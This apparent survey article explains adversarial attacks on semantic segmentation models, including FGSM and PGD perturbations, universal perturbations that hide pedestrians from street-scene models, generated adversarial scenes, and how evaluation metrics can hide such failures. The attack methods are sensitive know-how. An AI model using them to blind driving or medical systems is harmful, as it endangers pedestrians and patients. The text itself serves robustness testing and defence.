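# Realistic adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation models

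## Segmentation models and adversarial examples

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. A driving system uses it to tell road from pavement and pedestrians from walls, and a hospital may use it to outline a tumour for measurement. Segmentation models are neural networks, and like other neural networks they fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make them fail. Researchers first studied adversarial examples on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that work. Older attacks make very small changes to a real photograph. Later ones use a generative model to produce an entire image, which must look real but which the segmentation model gets wrong.

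### What a segmentation model computes

*Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) showed how to turn an image classifier into a segmentation model. A classifier's final layers discard position and output one score per class. The paper rewrote those layers as convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position, so that the network outputs a coarse grid of scores. Further layers enlarge the grid to the size of the input. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with $K$ possible classes yields $H \times W \times K$ scores, and the model assigns each pixel the class with the highest score. A street photograph of 2048 × 1024 pixels with 19 classes yields about 40 million scores.

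Training the network requires a label map for each image, in which annotators have marked the correct class of every pixel. The training loss is the sum of the classification losses at each pixel, so its gradient is also a sum over pixels. Each prediction depends on a wide window of the input, called the receptive field, which is 404 pixels across in one of Long and colleagues' networks. Changing one patch of road can therefore alter the predicted class of pixels well outside that patch.

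Three public datasets recur in the attack literature:

- Cityscapes holds street photographs from about 50 cities. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) lists 5,000 images with fine label maps, 20,000 with coarse ones, and 19 classes that count towards the score. The fine set splits into 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images, according to *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024), and the test label maps are secret, so outside testers mostly work on the 500.
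- ADE20K covers many kinds of everyday scene with 150 classes. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *AdvSPADE*, count 20,100 training and 2,000 validation images.
- SemanticKITTI consists of scans from a car's LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, flatten each scan into a 64 × 1024 image whose pixels store distances. It has 20 classes, one of which is "unlabeled" and stays out of the scoring.

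### Scoring a prediction

Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of true class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$. Then $\sum_j N_{ij}$ is the size of the true region of class $i$, and $\sum_j N_{ji}$ is the size of the region the model predicted for it. The usual measures are

$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i N_{ii}}{\sum_i \sum_j N_{ij}}$$

$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{N_{ii}}{\sum_j N_{ij} + \sum_j N_{ji} - N_{ii}}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \text{IoU}_i$$

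$$\text{Dice}_i = \frac{2N_{ii}}{\sum_j N_{ij} + \sum_j N_{ji}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the true and predicted regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. mIoU is the mean IoU over classes, and Dice is the usual measure in medical segmentation. For a single class, Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two measures rank predictions the same way, but Dice is higher whenever the overlap is partial.

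In a scan of 10,000 pixels, 200 of which are tumour, a model that finds no tumour has a pixel accuracy of 98%. A second model that marks 150 pixels as tumour, 100 of them correctly, has a pixel accuracy of 98.5%. Their tumour IoUs differ much more, at 0 for the first model and 100/250 = 0.4 for the second (a Dice score of 0.57). *Efficient Yet Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) advises against pixel accuracy because background pixels are in the majority. Benchmarks usually calculate mIoU by adding up the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, so the score for a single image can be far from the published figure.

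### Attacks within a pixel budget

An adversarial example is an input made to cause a model error that a human observer would not make. The standard way to keep the human out of trouble is to start from a real image $x$ and allow each pixel value to change by at most a fixed budget $\epsilon$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

This is a norm-bounded attack. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by up to eight steps.

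It is not obvious that so little should be enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves further than $\epsilon$, and a Cityscapes photograph has more than six million inputs. Random noise of the same size does little, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on that idea:

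$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full budget $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, this made GoogLeNet, a strong classifier at the time, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. In a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer $t$, the attacker instead subtracts the gradient sign of $L(\theta, x, t)$ (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

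A single step is cheap and fairly crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and does not look for the best perturbation. The slope at $x$ may no longer hold a full $\epsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and measures the slope afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

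The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget. In practice the attacker also keeps values between 0 and 1, and often starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. That is why PGD became the default test, but their evidence comes from classifiers of tiny images (MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR10's 32 × 32 photographs).

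Both formulas keep the same form for segmentation, where $y$ is a label map and $L$ is the loss averaged over pixels. The attack is harder because one perturbation has to change many predictions at once.

### What the attacker can read

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradients, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Testers call this white-box access. An attacker with black-box access has neither weights nor gradients, but may still be able to send the model images and see its outputs, perhaps a limited number of times (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*).

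Attackers who can't get a model's gradients usually use a surrogate model. They build adversarial examples against the surrogate, whose gradients they can compute, and then try them on the target. Success on the target is called transfer. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often, but less well than attacks with direct access. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier misread 89.4% of the FGSM images built against it and 40.9% of those built against a more robust network of the same general type. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because an attacker with a better surrogate, or with the model's own weights, may succeed much more often.

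### Why researchers questioned the budget

The budget is based on the assumption that an image within $\epsilon$ of the original looks the same to people. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that closeness in $L_p$-norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike to people.

A small distance isn't necessary for two images to look alike. Rotate or shift a photograph slightly and hardly anyone will mind, yet nearly every pixel value changes. In two such examples on 32 × 32 images, which Sharif and colleagues took from earlier work, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Budgets of a few 255ths come nowhere near that. (With a segmentation model the tester has to shift the label map along with the image, or the score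 will be meaningless.)

A small distance isn't sufficient either. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to name what they saw in unaltered images, in ordinary adversarial examples, and in images altered within a similar distance limit to mislead both people and the model. They repeated this for three distance measures: the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) and the largest change to any value ($L_\infty$).

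| Distance from the original | Correct on unaltered images | Correct on ordinary attacks | Correct on images built to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$: 4–5% of pixels on average, digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$: 6, CIFAR10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$: 0.1, CIFAR10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These budgets are large. An $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, on thumbnails that are already hard to read, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. So the "not sufficient" half probably matters less for a large street photograph with a budget of a few steps. The "not necessary" half doesn't depend on the threshold in this way, and it is the half that motivates generated images, because a tester who stays inside the budget never tries most of the images that would look normal.

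Gilmer and colleagues considered the perturbation budget from a security perspective, asking which real attackers need to stay close to an original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, will crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers only want to see the fight. They described a range of rules for the attacker, from strictest to loosest: only undetectable changes, any change that preserves the content, any input that would look real to a person, and no constraint at all. Norm-bounded attacks are at the strict end. Nobody can compare a frame from a car's camera with an original, which suggests that requiring inputs only to look real is often more sensible for driving.

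### Adversarial examples without a budget

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave that looser rule a formal definition. Let $O$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that an oracle (in effect, human judgement) gives to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

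$$A_u = \{x \in O : o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

that is, every realistic image that the oracle labels correctly and the model does not. There is no original image in the definition and no $\epsilon$. Norm-bounded examples form a subset, namely those that also lie within $\epsilon$ of a test image that the model gets right.

Without a perturbation budget, a tester can no longer rely on existing labels. An image close to a labelled photograph can take that photograph's label, but a person has to label an image made from scratch. Song and colleagues generated digits that a classifier misread and showed each to five crowd workers, whose majority vote settled the label. One of the classifiers they attacked had a mathematical certificate that no perturbation within $\epsilon = 0.1$ could succeed on more than 5.8% of images, yet 88.8% of the generated digits succeeded. The certificate is still valid because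 it covers only the neighbourhood of real images. Since the classifier got every generated image wrong by construction, the 88.8% is the share in which people saw the intended digit. For the digit 1 the share was 57.3%, so people did not see a one in over two in five of the images meant to show it.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed an open contest in which human judges would decide which images count. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get its code and weights and could submit any image. An image would count only if all the judges agreed on what it showed. One confident mistake on such an image would break the model, and the first model to last 90 days would win the main prize. The proposal came with a warm-up phase, and its task was deliberately one on which people don't disagree.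 Street scenes are less clear-cut. In Cityscapes, about 3% of the pixels in the coarse label maps have a different class from the one in the fine maps.

The term "unrestricted adversarial example" has since acquired a second meaning. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an altered version of a real image that keeps its meaning, that the model now gets wrong, and that people do not rate as noticeably more modified than real images. This definition excludes images generated from scratch. Most work on generated scenes for segmentation follows Song and colleagues, so a claim of "unrestricted" attack success can refer to either kind of image. In segmentation, testers must also choose how much error counts as a failure, because nearly every prediction contains a few wrong pixels.

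### Conditional GANs and diffusion models

To produce scenes from scratch, an attacker needs a generator that takes a label map as input. The map also serves as the ground truth for the generated image, to the extent that the image matches it. Two families of generator dominate. Researchers commonly compare their output with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images.

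A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates whether an image is real or generated. In a conditional GAN both also receive extra information $y$, here the label map, and training seeks

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z|y)))]$$

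As training proceeds, $D$ gets better at detecting generated images, and $G$ gets better at producing images that $D$ mistakes for real ones. After training, $G$ makes an image in one pass, and changing $z$ gives a different image of the same layout. "Adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between the two networks, not to attacks.

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, a fixed procedure mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $n$ in growing proportion,

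$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, and a network learns to predict the noise from $x_t$. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with the label map as a further input if the model is conditional. Many current models do this on a compressed encoding of the image and decode it at the end. Generation takes many passes where a GAN needs one, which leaves many points at which someone can intervene. Some samplers add no fresh randomness along the way, so the same starting noise and the same label map always give the same image.

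## What counts as fooling a segmentation model

A classifier outputs one label, and an attack on it succeeds when that label is wrong. A segmentation model can output a million labels or more, so the tester has to decide before the test what output the attacker wants and how to measure success. Published attacks differ on both, so a 90% success rate in one paper may not be comparable to a 90% success rate in another.

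An attacker can't treat the pixels one at a time. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, point out that the receptive fields of different output pixels overlap, so the pixels may compete. For example, the gradient for turning one pixel into road may point the opposite way from the gradient for turning its neighbour into pavement. The usual cross-entropy loss makes this worse because it can still be lowered by raising the confidence of pixels that already have their target class, possibly at the expense of pixels that don't. Metzen and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero for any pixel that had reached its target class with a confidence above 0.75.

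### Wrecking or replacing the whole output

The crudest goal is to make the model mislabel as many pixels as possible, whatever the wrong labels are. PGD does this when it raises the average loss within a fixed $\epsilon$. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that does a stated amount of damage. ALMAProx, for example, requires 99% of the pixel labels to be wrong. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) include it among the ten attacks they run in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*.

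Papers mostly report the outcome as mIoU. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), for example, describes an attack that pushes mIoU below 3% within ten iterations on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. For comparison, a model that labeled every pixel as background would score about 3.5% (0.74/21), since background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set, according to Halmosi and colleagues.

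Intermediate values are harder to interpret. *SegPAR* (2026), an attack that alters only a small share of the pixels, lowered one adversarially trained model's score on Cityscapes from 0.710 to 0.428. That drop could mean that the model segmented every class somewhat worse, or that it missed several classes entirely but still segmented the rest well.

A badly corrupted output is also easy to notice. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022) make this their main objection to earlier attacks. A person watching the output would see the damage, and a simple comparison with the previous video frame might also reveal it.

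A less conspicuous goal is to replace the output with the label map of another scene. Metzen and colleagues imagined burglars robbing a jewellery shop in front of a fixed camera while the segmentation keeps showing an empty shop. Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so they tried something harder. They picked the label map of one street and looked for a single perturbation, called a universal perturbation, that would make the model output that map for any photograph. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that this matters for driving because a camera may deliver 20 frames a second, which makes it hard to compute a new perturbation for every frame.

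The target was a version of Long and colleagues' network with an mIoU of 64.8%. Metzen and colleagues averaged the loss gradient over the whole Cityscapes training set, took 60 steps against its sign, and added the result to validation photographs that had played no part in the optimisation. Their success rate is the share of pixels whose predicted class matched the chosen map:

| Budget $\epsilon$ | 2/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 |
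|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels matching the other scene | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |

Some of that agreement would exist without the attack. Most street photographs have road at the bottom and buildings along the sides, so two unrelated label maps will match in many places. The 60.9% at the smallest budget may therefore not mean much, but 91.0% is hard to explain this way. A tester who uses this measure should also report the agreement before the attack.

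Metzen and colleagues then tried the same perturbation on PSPNet, a different segmentation model. PSPNet's mIoU against the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its output overlapped with the chosen street by only 9.5%. The attack transferred very well as a way to degrade the output, but hardly at all as a way to replace it with the chosen street.

### Erasing one class

For a driving system, the more worrying attack removes pedestrians from the model's prediction and leaves the rest of the scene intact. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, built the target map for such an attack by editing the model's own prediction. They gave each pixel labelled "person" the class of the nearest non-person pixel, such as road, pavement or wall, and left all other pixels unchanged. A targeted, iterative attack then pushes the model towards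 this edited map.

They scored the attack by the percentage of person pixels that changed class and the percentage of background pixels that kept theirs. On the Cityscapes validation images, with a separate perturbation for each image and a budget of about 10/255, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background. When they restricted the perturbation to the pixels where the model had found people, they could still hide most of the person pixels in their example image, although this worked less well at small budgets. The network was not strong (55.5% mIoU).

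Metzen and colleagues attempted the same thing with a universal perturbation, which they computed from the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. The goal has two parts and pedestrians cover few pixels, so an unweighted loss mostly preserves background. They introduced a weight $\omega$:

$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\Big\{\omega \sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal{I}_o} J_{ij} + (1-\omega)\sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal{I}_{bg}} J_{ij}\Big\}$$

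$\mathcal{I}_o$ is the set of pixels that the model originally labelled as pedestrian, $\mathcal{I}_{bg}$ is all the others, $\mathcal{I}$ is the two together, and $J_{ij}$ is the loss at one pixel relative to the edited map. On validation images at $\epsilon = 10/255$ the weight had a large effect:

| $\omega$ | No weighting | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 41% | 70% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
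| Background pixels preserved | 96% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

Hiding 92% of pedestrian pixels is the main result of this experiment, but the perturbation preserved only 86% of the background. In a 1024 × 512 image, the other 14% is some 70,000 pixels that changed class without helping the attack. Metzen and colleagues concede that someone who looked closely at the output would probably become suspicious. Perturbations made for each image separately achieved both goals almost perfectly, so the damage to the background comes from using one perturbation for every image. On CamVid, another street dataset, that single perturbation hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background without further tuning.

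Both experiments compare the model's output under attack with its prediction before the attack, because an attacker doesn't have the correct label map. This is a sensible way to measure what an attack changed, but it leaves out pedestrians the model had already missed. A tester who wants to know how many people the system fails to find has to compare its output with the annotators' labels.

Studies also differ in which misclassifications they count. Metzen and colleagues count a pedestrian pixel as hidden if it gets any other class, including "rider", which Cityscapes uses for people on bicycles and motorcycles, though an emergency braking system would presumably stop for a rider too. Research on backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger in the image later causes the error, often uses a stricter count. *RePAIR* (2026), for example, counts only pixels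 of the attacked class that turn into the class the attacker chose.

An attack's success rate can differ widely between classes. In a backdoor experiment in *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), the success rate for getting objects labeled as road was 0.94 for cars and 0.01 for trains. The paper attributes the difference to the scarcity of trains in the data.

### Adding and moving objects

Chen and colleagues added the goal of making a model predict objects that aren't there. They trained a generator network that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation of at most 10/255, and they tested three edits to the classes "person" and "rider". To remove people, the generator learned to make the model assign each of their pixels its second most likely class. To add people, it learned to make the model predict person-shaped regions taken from an external mask. To move people, it had to do both. A second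 branch of the network also learned ordinary segmentation, which was expected to help the generator change labels. Without this branch, the share of person pixels removed on Cityscapes fell from 74.71% to 62.87%.

The table shows the share of targeted pixels that took the intended class, followed by the share of other pixels that kept theirs.

| Edit | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
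| Remove people | 74.71% / 91.40% | 66.56% / 97.09% | 68.39% / 96.41% |
| Add people | 91.27% / 92.76% | 68.69% / 92.46% | 78.67% / 88.62% |
| Move people | 67.73% / 88.74% | 66.54% / 90.58% | 56.07% / 85.42% |

Adding a person was easier than removing one on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues guess that the model doesn't need to take the surroundings into account when it produces a false person. Moving a person was hardest. In their illustrated example, three false people appeared elsewhere, but the original people did not disappear completely. The generator in these tests was 4% of the size of the model it attacked. A generator twice the target's size removed over 96% of the person pixels, so the figures in the table understate what an attacker with more computing power could do.

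Two details limit what these results show about safety. In one example, the model labeled many of the removed people as cars, which Chen and colleagues consider hard to detect because cars are common in such scenes. But a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for another car still has an obstacle to brake for. Also, when they transferred the attack between models, they reported one overall success rate, such as 89.16% for removal, instead of separate rates for person and background pixels. Background pixels far outnumber person pixels, so that number doesn't show how many people disappeared.

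### The share of wrong pixels

Attacks on generated scenes need a criterion as well. Song and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, applied pixel by pixel, would admit nearly every image. Shen and colleagues therefore required the share of wrong pixels to exceed a threshold $\theta$:

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\big[o_{ij}(x) \ne S_{ij}(x)\big] > \theta$$

Here $o_{ij}(x)$ is the class a person would give to a pixel and $S_{ij}(x)$ is the class the model gives it. The paper sets the threshold $\theta$ to 0.95. The stated reason is that one wrong pixel shouldn't make an image adversarial and that the majority should be wrong, but a threshold of 0.5 would fit that reason equally well.

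The criterion has its merits. Nobody will dispute that a model has failed on an image when it gets more than 95% of the pixels wrong, and the result is a plain count of images. But it is so strict that severe damage can count as nothing. These are Shen and colleagues' results for norm-bounded attacks on real Cityscapes photographs, where the unattacked model had an mIoU of 0.756:

| Attack | mIoU under attack | Success rate at $\theta = 0.95$ |
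|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.339 | 0% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.196 | 0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.036 | 22.2% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 0.013 | 33.8% |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 0.009 | 15.6% |

FGSM at 8/255 cut the model's mIoU by about three quarters but had a success rate of zero. At 32/255, FGSM lowered mIoU more than PGD did, but its success rate was less than half of PGD's. AdvSPADE's generated scenes had a success rate of 84.4% at an mIoU of 0.010, nearly the same mIoU as the FGSM attack with a 15.6% success rate.

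An attack can reduce mIoU to almost zero and still miss the threshold for pixel errors. Suppose a model labels every pixel "building", and buildings cover 20% of the pixels. Its IoU is 0.2 for buildings and 0 for the other 18 classes, so its mIoU is about 0.01. But only 80% of its pixels are wrong, so the attack does not pass the 95% threshold. To reach 95%, the attacker has to corrupt the large, easy regions too, and a claimed success rate at $\theta = 0.95$ mostly measures whether that happened.

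A threshold can also apply to one class. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (Chen, Bentley and colleagues, 2019) attacks a model that outlines organs in abdominal CT scans and defines success as a 30% fall in an organ's Dice score. At one setting of attack strength, Dice fell from 94.71% to 59.51% for the liver and from 94.74% to 90.06% for the kidneys, so the same altered scans count as a success on the liver and a failure on the kidneys. Separate results for each organ are more useful to a hospital than a single result for the whole image.

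### A missing pedestrian

Suppose a street photograph has one million pixels and contains all five of a model's classes. Road covers 400,000 pixels and pedestrians cover 5,000. The model labels every pixel correctly until an attack makes it label all the pedestrian pixels as road, leaving its other labels unchanged.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 995,000 / 1,000,000 | 99.5% |
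| Road IoU | 400,000 / 405,000 | 0.988 |
| Pedestrian IoU | 0 / 5,000 | 0 |
| mIoU | (0.988 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 | 0.80 |
| Success at $\theta = 0.95$ | 0.5% of pixels wrong | No |
| Pedestrian pixels hidden / background preserved | 5,000 / 5,000 and 995,000 / 995,000 | 100% / 100% |

This is one of the worst errors a driving system can make, but the $\theta$ criterion does not count it. An mIoU of 0.80 suggests a moderate loss of accuracy. A model with an IoU of 0.80 for every class would have the same score but would still find most of each pedestrian. If all 19 Cityscapes classes were present instead of five, mIoU would be 0.95.

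Lowering $\theta$ doesn't help, because the threshold would have to be below 0.5% of the pixels to catch the missing pedestrians, and good models make more errors than that without any attack. One DeepLabV3+ model that Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) trained for *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* mislabels 3.6% of the pixels in ordinary Cityscapes photographs. A threshold that low would count a large part of the unattacked test set as successful attacks.

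### Averaging over a test set

Pedestrian IoU gives the right answer for that one photograph. Over a whole test set it depends on how the tester averages. Let $TP_{nc}$, $FP_{nc}$ and $FN_{nc}$ be the numbers of pixels in image $n$ that the model correctly assigns to class $c$, wrongly assigns to it, and wrongly leaves out of it. The two ways of scoring the class are

$$\text{IoU}_c^{\text{dataset}} = \frac{\sum_n TP_{nc}}{\sum_n (TP_{nc}+FP_{nc}+FN_{nc})}, \qquad \text{IoU}_c^{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n}\frac{TP_{nc}}{TP_{nc}+FP_{nc}+FN_{nc}}$$

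where the second average runs over the $N_c$ images that contain the class. Benchmarks use the dataset version. Add to the example a second photograph in which a pedestrian close to the camera covers 95,000 pixels and the model finds every one of them. Dataset-level pedestrian IoU is now 95,000/100,000 = 0.95, although the model missed everyone in half of the photographs. The per-image average is 0.5.

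Differences of this kind are large in real models. Wang and colleagues scored the same DeepLabV3+ predictions on unattacked Cityscapes images in several ways:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 96.38% |
| mIoU, pixels pooled over the dataset | 80.91% |
| mIoU, averaged within each image and then over images | 76.21% |
| mIoU, averaged over images for each class and then over classes | 70.18% |
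| The same, using only the worst 5% of images for each class | 17.13% |

The choice of average can change whether a model appears robust under attack. Halmosi and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model that other researchers had published as robust, using PASCAL VOC images and a budget of 8/255, and kept the most damaging of their ten attacks for each image. Dataset-level mIoU fell from 72.09% to 32.79%, while per-image mIoU fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. The model had probably become robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In one pair of examples, consistent with this explanation, the attacks removed the small birds from the predicted label maps but left much of a large bird in place.

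The per-image score is not always lower than the dataset-level score, though, so a tester should report both. For a model that Halmosi and colleagues trained themselves, the scores under attack were 5.88% at dataset level and 13.31% per image.

Per-image scores need a rule for classes that are absent. Wang and colleagues skip a class if the correct label map doesn't contain it, even when the model predicts it, because they didn't want a few stray "car" pixels to lower the score as much as missing a real car. An older convention gives such a class a score of 0, which would reduce the 70.18% in the table to 56.14%. Skipping is reasonable for attacks that remove objects but a poor choice for attacks that add them, because a false pedestrian on an empty street would make only a few road pixels wrong and would not change the pedestrian score.

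Even a per-image score combines all the pedestrians in a photograph, so one nearby person can outweigh several distant ones. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) demonstrates the problem by gradually filling in predictions for large and small objects. mIoU barely changes as the small objects go from missed to found. If annotators have outlined each object separately, as in Cityscapes, the tester can score each pedestrian instead.

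### Matching the measure to the harm

Some testers also measure what the vehicle would do. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) attacks a related kind of model, which draws road boundaries from a car's cameras. It counts the boundaries that disappear or appear, then passes the attacked map to a route planner. It records how often the planned path crosses a boundary that the model detected before the attack, and how often the path stops more than 5 metres early or strays more than 3.5 metres sideways.

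Few segmentation tests include a planner, but the same reasoning applies without one. The tester should first describe the harm in one sentence, naming the class, the change that matters and what the system would do as a result. The main score should count only that change, in each image or object where it could occur. A second score should cover the rest of the scene, and the tester should measure both before and after the attack. If the result is a success rate, the tester has to set the threshold before seeing any results, since almost any attack succeeds at some threshold.

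| Harm | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives at a pedestrian | Share of pedestrians whose pixels mostly turn into road or another drivable class | Share of other pixels preserved |
| The car brakes for nobody | Share of images with a false pedestrian region above a set size, including images without pedestrians | Share of other pixels preserved |
| A fixed camera shows an empty room during a burglary | Share of pixels that match the empty room, less the share that matched before the attack | IoU for "person" in each image |
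| A clinician measures an organ wrongly | Fall in that organ's Dice score for each patient | Dice scores of the other organs |
| The system loses track of the whole scene | mIoU, both per image and over the dataset | IoU of each class |

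## Running norm-bounded attacks as the baseline

A generated street scene that breaks a segmentation model is interesting only if a simpler attack would have done less damage. The obvious baseline is a norm-bounded attack on real photographs, but its strength depends heavily on how the tester runs it. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked a PSPNet that they had trained on adversarial examples, using Cityscapes photographs and a budget of 8/255. Plain PGD lowered its mIoU from 71.3% to 28.8% in 10 steps and to 4.0% in 100. Generated scenes that lowered this model's mIoU to 15% would look stronger than the 10-step attack, although the 100-step attack does far more damage.

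### Where the belief in robustness came from

Xie, Wang and colleagues published the best-known early attack on segmentation, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), in 2017. At each step, DAG sums the losses of the pixels where it has not yet fooled the model and adds the rescaled gradient to the perturbation. It stops once a set share of the pixels is misclassified. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) describes DAG as greedy. It is efficient, but it accumulates gradients until it succeeds and never tries to keep the perturbation small.

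In 2018, Arnab, Miksik and Torr published *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, a large study that used FGSM and iterative versions of it. They found that rescaling or otherwise transforming an adversarial image removed much of its effect. Xie and colleagues had already found that their adversarial examples transferred poorly between network architectures.

Later authors drew two different claims from this work. Gu and colleagues wrote that the two papers suggested ordinary segmentation models are inherently robust to transfer attacks. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) dispute the broader belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. The broader claim also covers attackers who have the model's weights, and the evidence on it is much clearer.

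Rony and colleagues argue that the 2018 study largely overestimated robustness because FGSM is only a rough test. It takes too few steps, given that one perturbation has to change up to two million predictions in a Cityscapes photograph, and the loss is also part of the problem.

### How cross-entropy misdirects the attack

Plain PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pixel is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the pixel's true class. The model computes its probabilities from raw class scores $u_k$, called logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to them is

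$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

For the true class, the size of this gradient is $1-p_y$. It is 0.99 for a pixel that the model already gets wrong with $p_y = 0.01$, and 0.10 for a pixel that the model gets right with $p_y = 0.90$. PGD adds up the contributions of all pixels before it takes the sign, so other things being equal, the pixel that is already wrong has about ten times as much influence as the one the attacker still needs to flip.

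The same problem appears in the loss values. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 at the misclassified pixel raises the loss by 2.3 but leaves the output unchanged. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.40 at the correctly classified pixel raises the loss by only 0.8, though that would change the label if there were only two classes. This hardly matters for an image classifier, where the attack is over once the single label is wrong, but an attack on a segmentation model can keep raising the loss while barely changing the label map. Gu and colleagues found that wrong pixels dominated the total loss during an attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet, and they proposed measuring progress by the share of wrong pixels instead.

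### Changing the weight of each pixel

The simplest remedy is to leave misclassified pixels out of the loss, as DAG does and as Metzen and colleagues did for targeted attacks. But later steps can then make those pixels correct again, because nothing in the loss keeps them misclassified.

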